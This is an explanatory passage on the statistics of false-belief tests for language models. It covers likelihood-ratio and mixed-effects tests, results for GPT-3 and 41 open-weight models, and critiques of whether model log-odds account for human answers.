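The arithmetic is easier to follow with right and wrong answers. Suppose a language model gets 108 of the 192 passages right, or 56.25%. One account is that it guesses, with a 50% chance of being right each time. A second account is that its chance of being right is whatever value best fits the results, which is 56.25%. The likelihood of an account is the probability of the model's actual answers if that account is true. These probabilities are tiny, so statisticians use their logs, which are −133.08 for guessing and −131.58 for the second account.

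Guessing is a special case of the second account, with the chance fixed at 50%. Statisticians call such a pair nested. The larger account can never fit worse than the smaller one, so a better fit alone proves nothing. What matters is how much better it fits:

statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood of the larger account − log-likelihood of the smaller one)

Here the statistic is 2 × 1.50 = 3.0. If the model were guessing, the statistic would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each extra quantity that the larger account estimates. With one extra quantity, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. The value of 3.0 is below that (p = 0.08), so 108 right answers are not enough to rule out guessing, but 110 would be.

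The same method works for log-odds. Each regression predicts the log-odds for every passage, and its likelihood is higher when its predictions are closer to the actual values. Both regressions include the knowledge cue, the location named first and the location named last, but only the larger one includes the knowledge state.

### Allowing for differences between stories

The guessing example treats the 192 passages as independent, but they are 12 stories in 16 versions each. If something in David's story helps a language model, it will probably help in several versions of that story. A mixed-effects model accounts for this by letting the stories differ in two ways. A random intercept gives each story its own baseline, which allows for a language model that always associates wine with fridges. A random slope gives each story its own effect of knowledge state, so seeing the move can matter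 more in David's story than in Sean's.

Random slopes let researchers draw conclusions about more than the stories they wrote. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* makes this point about research on syllogisms, where psychologists want to learn about syllogisms in general and have to treat the ones they used as a sample. Written out, the larger regression is:

log-odds = baseline + a × knowledge state + b × knowledge cue + c × first location + d × last location + the story's own baseline + the story's own shift × knowledge state + error

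The smaller regression fixes a at zero. It still lets individual stories shift in either direction, but assumes the shifts average to zero.

Because the passages are balanced, the result depends on just 12 numbers. For each story, take the average log-odds of its False Belief passages and subtract the average of its True Belief passages. If t is the mean of these 12 differences divided by its standard error, then:

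statistic = 12 × ln(1 + t²/11)

This formula holds whenever the regression estimates that the shift varies between stories. The statistic therefore measures both the size of the shift and its consistency across stories. For example, a language model whose log-odds shift by the same amount in six stories, and not at all in the other six, gets a statistic of 8.3 whether that shift is 0.3 or 3.

Twelve stories is a small number for this purpose. *To transform or not to transform*, which applies mixed-effects models to reaction times, notes that experiments typically sample many levels of a random factor. With only 12, the chi-squared distribution only roughly describes the test statistic. The statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance nearly 7% of the time rather than 5%, so a result just above 3.84 deserves some suspicion.

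### The result for GPT-3

Trott and colleagues preregistered this test and ran it on GPT-3 in 2022. Adding the knowledge state improved the fit considerably (chi-squared(1) = 18.6, p < 0.001), and the log-odds were lower in the True Belief passages, as expected. By the formula above, t is about 6.4, far larger than the small number of stories could explain.

The location named first also affected GPT-3's predictions, but the location named last had no reliable effect. When a passage named the Start location first, the log-odds of Start over End were 1.32 higher, which multiplies the odds by about 3.7. Because the wording was balanced, this bias does not produce the effect of knowledge state.

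Knowledge state shifted the log-odds by about 2.6 more with the implicit cue ("goes to get") than with the explicit one ("thinks"). Testing this difference, called an interaction, in the same way, by adding a term for the combination of state and cue, gave a statistic of 20.6.

The figure of 20.6 may be too high. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, advises researchers to include random slopes for the interaction they are testing when each story has several observations of every combination of features. Each false-belief story has four, but Trott and colleagues mention random slopes only for the knowledge state. If the interaction varies a lot between stories, their test overstates the evidence for it. They also tested each cue separately and found an effect both times (13.3 for the explicit cue and 18.8 for the implicit one),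 so the conclusion that GPT-3 was sensitive does not depend on the interaction test.

### The results for 41 open-weight models

The GPT-3 result came from a single model, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. For their 2026 study, Trott and colleagues ran the same test on 41 models from five families: Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and EleutherAI's Pythia.

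If none of the 41 models tested were sensitive, about two would still pass at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, so that a model passes only if its p-value is below 0.0012. Trott and colleagues used a slightly less strict version, the Holm-Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/41, the next smallest with 0.05/40, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This still keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%.

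After this correction, 14 of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive to the knowledge state, all in the right direction. Their statistics ranged from 11.9 to 21.4, so GPT-3's 18.6 would have been among the higher ones. All 14 would also have passed the stricter Bonferroni correction, which requires a statistic of at least about 10.5. They would pass even with p-values from the t distribution, which is better suited to a sample of 12 stories and raises the p-value for a statistic of 11.9 from 0.0006 to about 0.001.

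Accuracy was low overall, averaging 56.4% across the 41 models. That is close to the score in the guessing example, which had 108 right answers. OLMo 2 13B did better, at 74.5%.

Trott and colleagues also fit a single regression to the data from all the models, with a random slope for each language model. Knowledge state again improved the fit (chi-squared(1) = 14.78, p < 0.001). On average, the log-odds were 1.5 lower in True Belief passages, with a standard error of 0.37. Based on that standard error, the effect appears to have a standard deviation of about 2.4 across models, so the average describes most individual models poorly.

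The pooled test also supports a narrower conclusion than the separate tests. Trott and colleagues describe random slopes for language models but none for stories, so the result shows that models like these tend to respond to knowledge state in these 12 stories, but it provides little evidence about other stories. The 41 models are not 41 independent pieces of evidence either. When Trott and colleagues correlated the models' log-odds with one another, the models clustered strongly by family, as one would expect because a base model and its instruction-tuned version share most of their training.

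### Seven larger models

Seven other models were too large for the main analysis, so Trott and colleagues ran them through a hosted service and reported the results in an appendix. These were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, and the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 72B. All seven responded to what the character knew. Accuracy ranged from 57.8% for the tuned Mixtral model to 73.4% for the tuned Llama 3 70B.

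The two groups faced different thresholds, so their pass rates of seven out of seven and 14 out of 41 aren't directly comparable. Correcting for only seven tests lets a model pass with a much lower statistic, and the appendix reports only that all seven statistics were above 6. In the main sample, after 14 models had passed, the next would have needed about 9.7. If the weakest of the seven scored close to 6, it would have failed there.

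The tuned Mixtral model got only 111 passages right, barely enough to rule out guessing in the simple test, but its log-odds shifted reliably with what the character knew.

### What a failed test means

The other 27 models in the main sample may still respond to what characters know. A failed test means that the evidence was too weak to show an effect, and 12 stories often provide weak evidence.

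A language model that responds equally in six stories and not at all in the other six would have a statistic of 8.3. It would pass easily if it were the only model in the study (p = 0.004), but it would fail as one of 41. To pass, it would have to respond in at least seven stories, even if its log-odds didn't vary in any other way. Yet a model that responds to the character's knowledge in half of all stories is clearly sensitive to it.

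Random slopes are part of the reason for this. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how people understand unfamiliar accents, notes that adding random slopes tends to reduce false positives but can increase false negatives. Leaving them out of the false-belief test would be worse, because a strong effect in two or three stories could then be mistaken for a general one. Writing more stories is the better remedy. With 24 stories, a model that responded in half of them would get a statistic of 16.6 instead of 8.3 and pass comfortably.

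Researchers claiming that a model is insensitive should report the estimated shift in its log-odds with a confidence interval. The claim is justified only if the interval excludes every shift large enough to matter. Researchers could also pool the 27 models that failed and test them together. Choosing models because they failed makes an effect harder to find, so a positive result would be good evidence that some of them are sensitive.

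### How much size matters

To find out what makes some models better than others, Trott and colleagues predicted each model's accuracy from its number of parameters, the number of tokens in its training text, and whether it was instruction-tuned. Together, these three factors explained 44% of the variation in accuracy. Only the number of parameters had a reliable effect, with accuracy rising by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase (p < 0.001).

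Trott and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the GPT-3 family in 2022. They tested versions from about 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and the smallest did no better than chance.

However, size leaves much of the difference between models unexplained. OLMo 2 13B did better than OLMo 2 32B, which has more than twice as many parameters. By the eight-point rule, the models with around 70 billion parameters should beat a 13-billion-parameter model of similar quality by about six points, but none of them reached OLMo 2 13B's 74.5%.

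In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models and found that larger models were more accurate on False Belief passages but less accurate on True Belief ones.

The table uses their figures for OLMo 2 to show how many times each model preferred the Start location at the end of its main training stage, with the two knowledge cues combined. Start is the right answer in the 96 False Belief passages and the wrong answer in the 96 True Belief passages.

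| Model | Start preferred, False Belief | Start preferred, True Belief | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 26 | 23 | 3 | 51.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 29 | 15 | 14 | 57.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 71 | 44 | 27 | 64.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87 | 43 | 44 | 72.9% |

The larger models in this family make more mistakes on True Belief passages (43 for the 32B model, against 23 for the 1B model) because they favour the Start location more often in general. But the difference between the two conditions grows with each increase in model size, so the larger models are better at distinguishing a character who saw the move from one who did not.

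Accuracy in the table rises by about 14 points per tenfold increase in parameters, compared with eight points in the larger sample, but four models from one family cannot establish a general rate. The 32B model also scores higher than the 13B model in the table, whereas Trott and colleagues found the reverse. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested earlier saved versions than Trott and colleagues did, which may explain this disagreement as well.

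Kouwenhoven and colleagues also estimate that each additional billion parameters raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.05. This estimate probably applies only to base models on False Belief passages with "thinks", the reference condition in their regression, although they present it as an effect that ignores the other variables. If it applied to all models and conditions, a 70-billion-parameter model would be right about 97% of the time, assuming a one-billion-parameter model is at chance. No model in these studies comes close to that overall.

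### Size helps only with enough training text

The 41-model study found no reliable effect of the amount of training text, but it was not well suited to detecting one. Models in the same family usually train on much the same text, so the amount varies mainly between families, which also differ in many other ways.

Rivière and colleagues studied the question by following models through training. Both the OLMo 2 and Pythia families come with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The Pythia models were trained on at most 299 billion tokens, while the OLMo 2 models were trained on between 3.9 and 5 trillion in their main training stage, at least 13 times as many.

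Models needed both size and a large amount of training text to improve. The Pythia models stayed at chance throughout training, even with 12 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 1B did not improve even after training on four trillion tokens. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B improved, towards the end of the main training stage. In a regression over all the checkpoints, model size and amount of training text had a positive interaction (0.07, p < 0.001), meaning that additional parameters helped more when the model had been trained on more text.

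That p-value is too low. The regression gave each language model its own baseline but not its own rate of learning, so it treats many similar checkpoints from a few training runs as separate observations. The comparison between families is also flawed, because Pythia and OLMo 2 differ in the content of their training text as well as its quantity. The improvement within the two larger OLMo 2 models is better evidence for the effect of training, since the family stays the same.

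Pythia 12B scored at chance overall because it favoured the object's true location whether or not the character had seen the object move. Averaged over its training, it got 64.1% of True Belief passages right, almost the same as OLMo 2 13B (64.2%), but only 34.3% of False Belief passages. It preferred the Start location about 34% of the time when the character missed the move and 36% when the character saw it.

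### When the ability appears during training

Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared performance on the false-belief task with performance on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. BLiMP tests 67 grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model is right when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. OLMo 2 learned grammar much sooner than the false-belief task, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gap.

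According to the main text, OLMo 2 passed 80% on BLiMP after 0.05% of its training tokens and rose above chance on the false-belief task after 12.5%, a point described there as about 25 times later. The second percentage is 250 times the first. The appendix gives 25 billion tokens for grammar and at least 300 billion for stable above-chance performance on false beliefs, a ratio of at least 12.

The 0.05% should most likely read 0.5%. The comparison in the appendix uses OLMo 2 7B, which was trained on 3.9 trillion tokens according to Rivière and colleagues. Half a percent of that is about 20 billion, which fits the appendix, while 0.05% is only two billion. The corrected figure also gives the ratio of 25 in the main text. 12.5% of the total is about 490 billion tokens, which is consistent with "at least 300 billion". The false-belief task therefore seems to have taken between 12 and 25 times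 as much text as grammar.

Even this ratio depends on the thresholds the researchers chose, which were 80% for grammar but only better than chance for false beliefs. The gap would be wider if they had used the same threshold for both.

Pythia 12B may have failed because its training ended too soon. It stopped at 299 billion tokens, about the point where OLMo 2 7B was only beginning to perform reliably above chance. If so, a researcher who used Pythia 12B as the distributional baseline would underestimate how much a model can learn from text.

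Rivière and colleagues place the improvement late in training, while 12.5% sounds early. The spacing of their checkpoints may explain part of the difference. They chose checkpoints at logarithmic intervals, with many near the beginning and few near the end. On a logarithmic scale from one billion to 3.9 trillion tokens, the 12.5% point, 490 billion tokens, is three-quarters of the way along.

Learning was also much less steady for false beliefs than for grammar. OLMo 2's BLiMP scores rose and then stayed high, but its false-belief scores rose and fell, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw considerable variation when they tested every saved checkpoint of the 7B model. They take the contrast as a hint that the two abilities have different causes, but some of it may come from the size of the tests. They used about 6,700 BLiMP pairs and only 96 passages for each knowledge state. If five borderline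 passages change sign, the false-belief score moves by about five points, whereas the same number of changes would barely affect an average over thousands of pairs.

A model might learn to keep track of what happens in a story after it learns grammar but before it learns to track beliefs. Rivière and colleagues tested this by adding factual endings to the passages, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". OLMo 2 13B generally improved on questions about the object's location earlier than on the false-belief task, and it reached higher scores on the location questions.

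Results were less orderly for questions about the characters. The model learned to name the person who moved the object, but throughout training it tended to give the same name when asked who had put the object in its first location. The correct answer to that second question is the character whose belief the false-belief task is about. Making the wording of the two questions as similar as possible did not remove the error. OLMo 2 13B could thus often predict where David would look for the wine without being able to identify David as the person who had put it in the garage.

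## Testing whether the model's preferences account for the human effect

A language model can respond reliably to what David saw and still predict people's answers poorly. The distributional baseline test therefore uses the model's log-odds to predict each person's answer, then checks whether adding the character's knowledge state improves the prediction.

### The two regressions

Each participant answered with either the Start or the End location. A regression for such answers predicts the odds of a Start answer, which are its probability divided by the probability of an End answer. It uses the natural log of the odds because that can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The smaller regression is:

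ln(odds of a Start answer) = baseline + a × log-odds + b × knowledge cue + c × first location + d × last location + story terms

The larger regression adds the knowledge state:

ln(odds of a Start answer) = baseline + a × log-odds + b × knowledge cue + c × first location + d × last location + **k × knowledge state** + story terms

The left side is human data, and the log-odds on the right come from the language model. A likelihood-ratio test then compares the two regressions, as it did for the language model's own sensitivity.

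Suppose a language model gives log-odds of 0.5 for both versions of Sean's story, with the same cue and order of locations, but 80% of people answer "box" when Sean missed the move and 20% when he watched it. The log-odds can't explain this difference because they are identical. The smaller regression has to predict the same answers for both versions, while the larger one fits better because k lets its predictions differ. The value of k is the residual effect, the part of the human response to knowledge state that remains after controlling for the log-odds.

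If the log-odds accounted for the human effect, researchers who knew the log-odds for a passage would not predict people's answers any better by also knowing k (whether Sean saw the move).

If the coefficient a were 1 and the other terms were zero, people would choose each location in proportion to the probability the language model gives it. But the regression fits a to the human answers, so it can predict a strong preference in people from a weak one in the language model.

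### The result for GPT-3

Trott and colleagues ran this comparison in 2022 on their 613 human answers, controlling for GPT-3's log-odds. Adding the knowledge state improved the fit (chi-squared(1) = 30.4, p < 0.001). They concluded that exposure to language statistics can't fully explain how people answer, "at least insofar as those statistics are reflected in GPT-3".

Jones and colleagues report that without the control for GPT-3's log-odds, the statistic for the effect of knowledge state on people is 31.7. They write the regression in a shorter form, predicting the proportion of Start answers from only the log-odds and the knowledge state. But they report the same 30.4 with the control, so they probably reused the original, longer regression. Anyone repeating the test should use that version.

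The statistic drops by 1.3, or 4%, when GPT-3's log-odds are added to the regression. As in the sensitivity test, the statistic depends on the effect's consistency across stories as well as its size, so a 4% drop doesn't mean that GPT-3 explains 4% of the human effect. Suppose that controlling for a language model halved the human effect in every story. The average effect and the differences between stories would both be halved. If those differences made up most of the uncertainty, the statistic would hardly change, even though the language model had accounted for half of the effect.

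### The results for 41 models

Trott and colleagues (2026) repeated the test separately for each of their 41 models, using the same human answers. Adding the knowledge state improved the fit every time, with test statistics from 123.6 to 195.4. For the seven larger models in the appendix, the statistics ranged from 117.6 to 174.5. No model's log-odds fully accounted for the human effect, including those of the 14 models that had passed the sensitivity test.

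These numbers are four to six times as large as GPT-3's 30.4, but they don't show that the newer models leave a larger gap, because the two studies describe different regressions. The 2022 regression let the effect of knowledge state vary from story to story, so the evidence came from how consistent the effect was across 12 stories. The 2026 paper describes only a random intercept for each item, which assumes that knowledge state has the same effect in every item. Under that assumption, the 613 answers count as a much larger amount of independent evidence about the effect, which raises the statistic.

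The formula for the sensitivity test shows that the two scales have little in common. It applies only loosely to one-word answers, but it implies that a statistic of 30.4 from 12 stories corresponds to an average effect about 11 times its standard error. A statistic of 123.6 would require an average effect about 570 times its standard error, which is far too large to be plausible for an experiment of this kind.

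It's also unclear whether an "item" in the 2026 regression is one of the 12 stories or one of the 192 passages, but the size of the statistics suggests that it is a passage. With a baseline for each story and no control for log-odds, 613 answers that were 82.7% correct would give a statistic of about 285 for knowledge state, if people were equally accurate in both conditions. Controlling for a language model that ignores the character's knowledge should barely change that figure. Several of the 41 models were at or near chance, so some of the reported statistics should be close to 285 if items were stories, but the highest is 195.4.

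A separate baseline for each passage would explain the lower figure. The smaller regression could then fit some of the human effect by assigning high baselines to passages that happen to be False Belief ones, so adding the knowledge state would improve the fit less. By a rough calculation, this would reduce the statistic without a control to between 165 and 185, much closer to the reported maximum. Repeating the 2026 test with a baseline for each story should therefore give larger statistics than the published ones.

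With either kind of baseline, the regression still needs to let the effect itself vary between stories. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* explains that leaving out real variation produces too many false positives. The 2026 conclusion would probably hold under this stricter regression, because the human effect was consistent across stories in the 2022 analysis. The published statistics don't establish this, but rerunning all 48 models with the 2022 regression would be a simple way to check, and would also put GPT-3 and the newer models on the same scale.

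In the 2026 results, the lowest statistic for the 41 models is 37% below the highest, but this difference also doesn't measure the share of the human effect that the best model explains.

### What the test detects and what it misses

An invented example shows what affects the statistic. Suppose researchers collect 400 human answers, half of them to False Belief passages. In every story, 80% of people answer Start in the False Belief version and 20% do in the True Belief version. The regressions leave out the cue, the order of locations and the story terms to keep the arithmetic simple.

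One language model has a very weak preference for the right location in every story. The other has a much stronger preference in half of the stories and none in the rest.

| Language model | Log-odds, False Belief | Log-odds, True Belief | Log-likelihood without knowledge state | Log-likelihood with knowledge state | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.01 in every story | −0.01 in every story | −200.16 | −200.16 | 0 |
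| Patchy | 1 in half, 0 in half | −1 in half, 0 in half | −238.71 | −200.16 | 77.1 |

For the weak model, a is 138.6 in the smaller regression. Multiplying this by 0.01 gives 1.386, the log odds of an 80% chance, so the regression predicts 80% Start answers in False Belief passages and 20% in True Belief ones. The 320 common answers each have a probability of 0.8 and the 80 uncommon ones a probability of 0.2, so the log-likelihood is 320 × ln 0.8 + 80 × ln 0.2 = −200.16. Because the predicted rates already match the observed rates exactly, adding the knowledge state can't improve the fit, and the statistic is 0.

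No value of a can do the same for the patchy model. Where its log-odds are 1 or −1, the regression can again predict 80% and 20%. Where they are 0, multiplying them by a still gives 0, so the regression predicts 50% in both conditions. Those 200 answers contribute 200 × ln 0.5 = −138.63 to the log-likelihood, compared with −100.08 for the other 200. The larger regression can use the knowledge state to predict all 400 answers, which raises the log-likelihood by 38.55 and gives a statistic of 77.1.

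According to the test, the weak model fully accounts for the human effect and the patchy model does not. But people choose the Start location 60 percentage points more often in False Belief passages than in True Belief ones. If each model's answers were sampled from its own probabilities, the difference would be 23 points for the patchy model and only half a point for the weak one.

The test can detect when people respond to a character's knowledge in passages where the language model doesn't, or when their responses vary across passages in different proportions from the model's. It can't detect when the model's effect is weaker than the human effect by the same proportion in every passage.

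This kind of rescaling also happens in real studies. Psycholinguists often use a word's surprisal, the negative log of the probability a language model gives it, to predict how long people take to read the word. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) reports that larger language models generally produce smaller surprisal values, which regressions offset with larger coefficients.

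### Fixing the scale in advance

Researchers can detect a uniformly weak effect if they don't fit a to the answers they want to explain. The simplest option is to set a to 1, so that the language model's probabilities have to match the human proportions directly. In the example, this raises the weak model's statistic from 0 to 151.8 and lowers the patchy model's slightly to 66.6, which reverses the order of the two models.

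Setting a to 1 may be too strict, though. A language model's preferences could follow the right pattern but all be weaker than people's, for reasons unrelated to beliefs. A better option is to estimate a from other material and then use that value for the false-belief passages.

*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) describes an analysis of this kind for sentences that mislead the reader. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", readers first assume that the girl did the feeding and have to reconsider at "was". They take over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words than in a version that begins "The girl who was fed the lamb".

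The language model GPT-2 correctly predicts the direction of the effect. Its surprisal for those words is about four bits higher in the misleading version. In their analysis, Huang and colleagues estimated that each extra bit adds about two milliseconds to reading time. At that rate, GPT-2 predicts a slowdown of about eight milliseconds, but the human slowdown is nearly 40 times as large. If the researchers had estimated the rate from the misleading sentences, they could have arrived at 75 milliseconds per bit, and the shortfall would have disappeared.

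A false-belief study could set its scale with ordinary unfinished sentences that have two plausible endings. People should disagree on how to finish them, because a question everyone answers correctly gives little information about the scale. Factual questions about where the object is would therefore be a poor choice, especially after attention checks have removed everyone who answered those questions wrong.

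A uniformly weak effect can cause only one kind of error, which is that a language model passes when it should fail. Every published model has failed, so this weakness hasn't distorted the results so far, but it would matter if a later model passed. The objections that threaten the existing results are about problems that could make a model fail even though text statistics do explain the human answers.

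### A noisy measure of text statistics

The most serious of these objections applies to statistical control in general. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, so controlling for temperature should remove the correlation between them. In their simulated data for 120 days, this control reduces the correlation from 0.49 to −0.02.

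The simulation then replaces the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot the day felt. Only 40% of the variation in these ratings reflects the real temperature, which is typical for a single question in psychology. After controlling for the ratings, ice cream sales and deaths still have a highly significant correlation of 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 simulation runs, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths independently of heat. More data makes this mistake more likely, because the leftover correlation becomes easier to detect.

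In the distributional baseline test, text statistics correspond to temperature, one language model's log-odds to the heat ratings, and knowledge state to ice cream sales. If the log-odds are a noisy measure of what text statistics would predict, knowledge state will appear to have its own effect even if text statistics explain everything.

GPT-3's log-odds are a noisy measure of language statistics in general, even though the model produces the same numbers every time it processes a passage. The noise comes from whatever is particular to GPT-3, such as an association between wine and fridges that a model trained on slightly different text would not have. This noise would not matter if the claim were only about GPT-3. Trott and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their qualification about GPT-3, but they don't show how much it matters.

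The effect can be large. Suppose, for the same 400 human answers, that text statistics favour the right location equally in every story. A noisy language model's log-odds reflect this with a value of 1 in False Belief passages and −1 in True Belief ones, plus a random error of 1 or −1 in each passage. Its log-odds are therefore 2 or 0 in False Belief passages and 0 or −2 in True Belief ones. The statistic comes to 77.1, the same as for the patchy model, so a researcher can't tell from it whether the language model responds to knowledge in only half of the stories or in all of them with a lot of noise.

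Averaging several models would help to separate the two. If different language models make independent errors, averaging partly cancels them out. In the example, averaging two equally noisy models lowers the statistic from 77.1 to 48.9, and averaging four lowers it to 27.7. Averaging several copies of the patchy model does not change the statistic if they all miss the same stories.

The 2026 study analysed each model's log-odds separately, but its data would also allow a combined analysis. This should include models from different families, because related models tend to share their errors. It should also rescale each model's log-odds before averaging them, so that the models with the largest values don't dominate the average. If the residual effect kept shrinking as the analysis added more families, noise would be a plausible explanation. If the effect levelled off well above zero, the explanation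 would have to be something that all the models share.

Putting all 41 sets of log-odds into one regression with separate coefficients risks overfitting. The regression might find a weighted sum that happens to separate the True Belief from the False Belief passages in these 12 stories, which would remove the residual effect even if the models' preferences don't explain it. Researchers could avoid this by giving every model equal weight, or by choosing the weights on some stories and testing them on others.

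Westfall and Yarkoni recommend a more formal approach, structural equation modelling, which treats the quantity of interest (here, what text statistics predict) as unobserved and uses several imperfect measures of it to estimate how noisy each one is. When only one measure is available, as with GPT-3, researchers can assume different levels of noise and report where the conclusion changes. For example, Westfall and Yarkoni reanalysed two questionnaires for agreeableness and found that each predicted drug use independently of the other only if at least 92% of the variation in each score was genuine rather than noise. The estimates were 73% and 79%, so the evidence for two separate effects was poor.

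This approach needs a carefully specified regression. In the blog post *statistical control*, Jan Vanhove simulated 300 cases in which one factor influenced an outcome and a second, correlated factor did not. With noisy measures of both, ordinary regression gave the irrelevant factor a coefficient of 0.44, higher than the 0.35 it gave the real cause. Specifying how noisy the measures were did not fix this. The irrelevant factor's coefficient fell close to zero (0.06) only when the regression also allowed for the correlation between the underlying factors. A false-belief analysis would likewise have to let the underlying text statistics differ between True Belief and False Belief passages.

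The test may also need more participants. In one set of simulations, Westfall and Yarkoni found that detecting a modest independent effect (a correlation of 0.2) took about 200 observations with a perfectly reliable control variable, 400 with a fairly reliable one and 2,300 with an unreliable one. Knowledge state has a much larger effect on people, so 613 answers might be enough, depending on how noisy the log-odds are.

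Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the models' log-odds contain a lot of variation that people don't share. Trott and colleagues ran the comparison in reverse, starting with the knowledge state and adding each model's log-odds. They scored the improvement with the Akaike Information Criterion, which penalizes each added predictor. The best result was an improvement of about 8, equivalent to a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 10, and some models added nothing. Once researchers know whether the character saw the move, the log-odds therefore add little to predictions of how people will answer. This could mean that the log-odds are noisy, or that they reflect real patterns in text that people don't follow. It's also possible that the passages do differ for people, but that about three human answers per passage are too few to show it.

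### Whether a better predictor would remove the residual

Averaging can only remove errors that differ between language models. If all current models estimate some probabilities badly, their average will too. Research on misleading sentences tests this possibility, because many kinds of language models underestimate how much such sentences slow people down. Some researchers have concluded that word predictability can't explain the slowdown.

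Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) challenge that conclusion in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on misleading sentences and human reading times so that the models' surprisal values would match how long people took. The adjusted models captured the human slowdown on new sentences with different ambiguous verbs. They also predicted reading times for ordinary text better than before and kept their general language abilities.

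Yoshida and colleagues ran into the same scale problem that the weak model illustrates in the example. In their early attempts, training lowered the surprisal of ordinary words, so the regression assigned more milliseconds to each bit, which inflated the predicted slowdown. They prevented this by penalising changes in the regression's coefficients.

Yoshida and colleagues' result shows that a poor fit from existing language models doesn't prove that no next-word predictor could fit. Similarly, a residual effect for 48 models in the false-belief task doesn't rule out another model whose log-odds account for the human answers. But a model trained on human responses would no longer be a distributional baseline. Yoshida and colleagues' models learned from human reading times, so they show that word probabilities could explain the slowdown, but not that people could learn those probabilities from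 text. Showing that text statistics are enough to explain the human answers in the false-belief task would require a model that matches those answers without being trained on them.

A related possibility is that people and language models learn similar statistics but use them under different limits. Timkey and colleagues tested one such limit by varying how many possible readings of a sentence a model could track at once, from one to 1,000. They used a type of model that explicitly works out the grammar of a sentence. When the model could track fewer readings, it predicted larger slowdowns, but they were still far smaller than the human ones.

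Human limits are an even less likely explanation in the false-belief task. Answering from memory should have made people worse at the task, but they responded to the character's knowledge more strongly than the models did.

### Whether the relationship is a straight line

The regressions also assume that each extra unit of log-odds has the same effect on the log of people's odds, which may be false. For instance, people might commit fully to a location as soon as the evidence even slightly favours it, so that log-odds of 0.2 and 2 lead to the same human answers.

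Suppose a language model has log-odds of 0.2 in half of the False Belief passages and 2 in the other half, with the signs reversed for True Belief. If 80% of people choose the right location in every passage, the straight-line regression predicts too few right answers where the log-odds are small and slightly too many where they are large. Adding the knowledge state fixes this and produces a statistic of 60.5. The language model gives the right location the higher probability in every passage, and its log-odds are enough to predict the human proportions exactly, so the residual effect comes entirely from fitting the wrong shape of curve.

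The remedy is to add non-linear terms to both regressions before testing the knowledge state. In this example, adding the cube of the log-odds is enough to reduce the statistic to 0. Real data require a more flexible method, such as a generalised additive model, which estimates a smooth curve from the data.

Studies of reading suggest that a straight line often works well. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (2024) compared straight lines with flexible curves as models of how reading times vary with surprisal. In three of four kinds of reading, the curves did not predict new data significantly better or worse than the lines. But choosing between two locations is a different response from reading a word, so this is only indirect support.

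Fitting a curve also seems unlikely to make the preferences of the models tested so far account for the human effect. GPT-3 and the best of the 41 models each preferred the wrong location in 49 of the 192 passages. If people's answers depended only on which location the model favoured, any curve would still predict the wrong answer for those passages, however steep it was around zero.

Some of those errors come from the wording of the last sentence, however. GPT-3 leaned towards the Start location after "thinks" and towards the End location after "goes to get". The same preference for Start might therefore be weak evidence after "thinks" but strong evidence after "goes to get". The regressions partly allow for this by including the knowledge cue, but the curve should also be allowed to differ between the two cues. Adding such curves would take little work, since the log-odds and the human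 answers are public, but neither study of the false-belief task reports doing so.

### Whether 12 stories are enough

The last objection is that there are few stories, so the chi-squared distribution gives only an approximate p-value. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* examined medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. The likelihood-ratio test gave too many false positives when there were few groups, especially when the groups were large. The false-belief data have a similar structure, with many answers to each of a few stories.

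The problem is real but too small to explain a statistic of 30.4, because an average effect 11 times its standard error would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance under any reasonable correction. Simulations in *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* also showed no rise in false positives when the regression misspecified how items varied, but they used different items in each condition, whereas the false-belief task uses the same stories in both.

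Researchers can avoid relying on the chi-squared distribution by simulating the test. *Text embedding models yield detailed conceptual knowledge maps* did this for students' quiz answers, and the same steps would work here:

1. Fit the smaller regression, without the knowledge state, to the real answers.
2. Use it to generate 613 artificial answers, so that knowledge state has no average effect beyond the log-odds.
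3. Fit both regressions to the artificial answers and record the statistic.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the real one.

If none of the artificial statistics reached 30.4, the p-value would be 1/10,001, or about 0.0001.

The same method could test whether noise explains the residual effect. Researchers would simulate answers assuming that text statistics account for the whole effect, then add noise to the log-odds before fitting the regressions. They could base the amount of noise on how much language models from different families disagree. If test statistics as large as 30.4 were common in these simulations, the GPT-3 result would be weak evidence about whether text statistics are enough. If such values were rare even with a lot of noise, the result would be much stronger evidence than it is now that text statistics are not enough.

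Simulations cannot show that the result holds for stories unlike these 12. With so few stories, the test can also easily miss a moderate residual effect, which makes a future pass hard to interpret. A claim that a language model fully accounts for human answers therefore needs a confidence interval for k, as does the shift in a model's log-odds when the claim is that the model is insensitive.

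## Measuring how large the gap is

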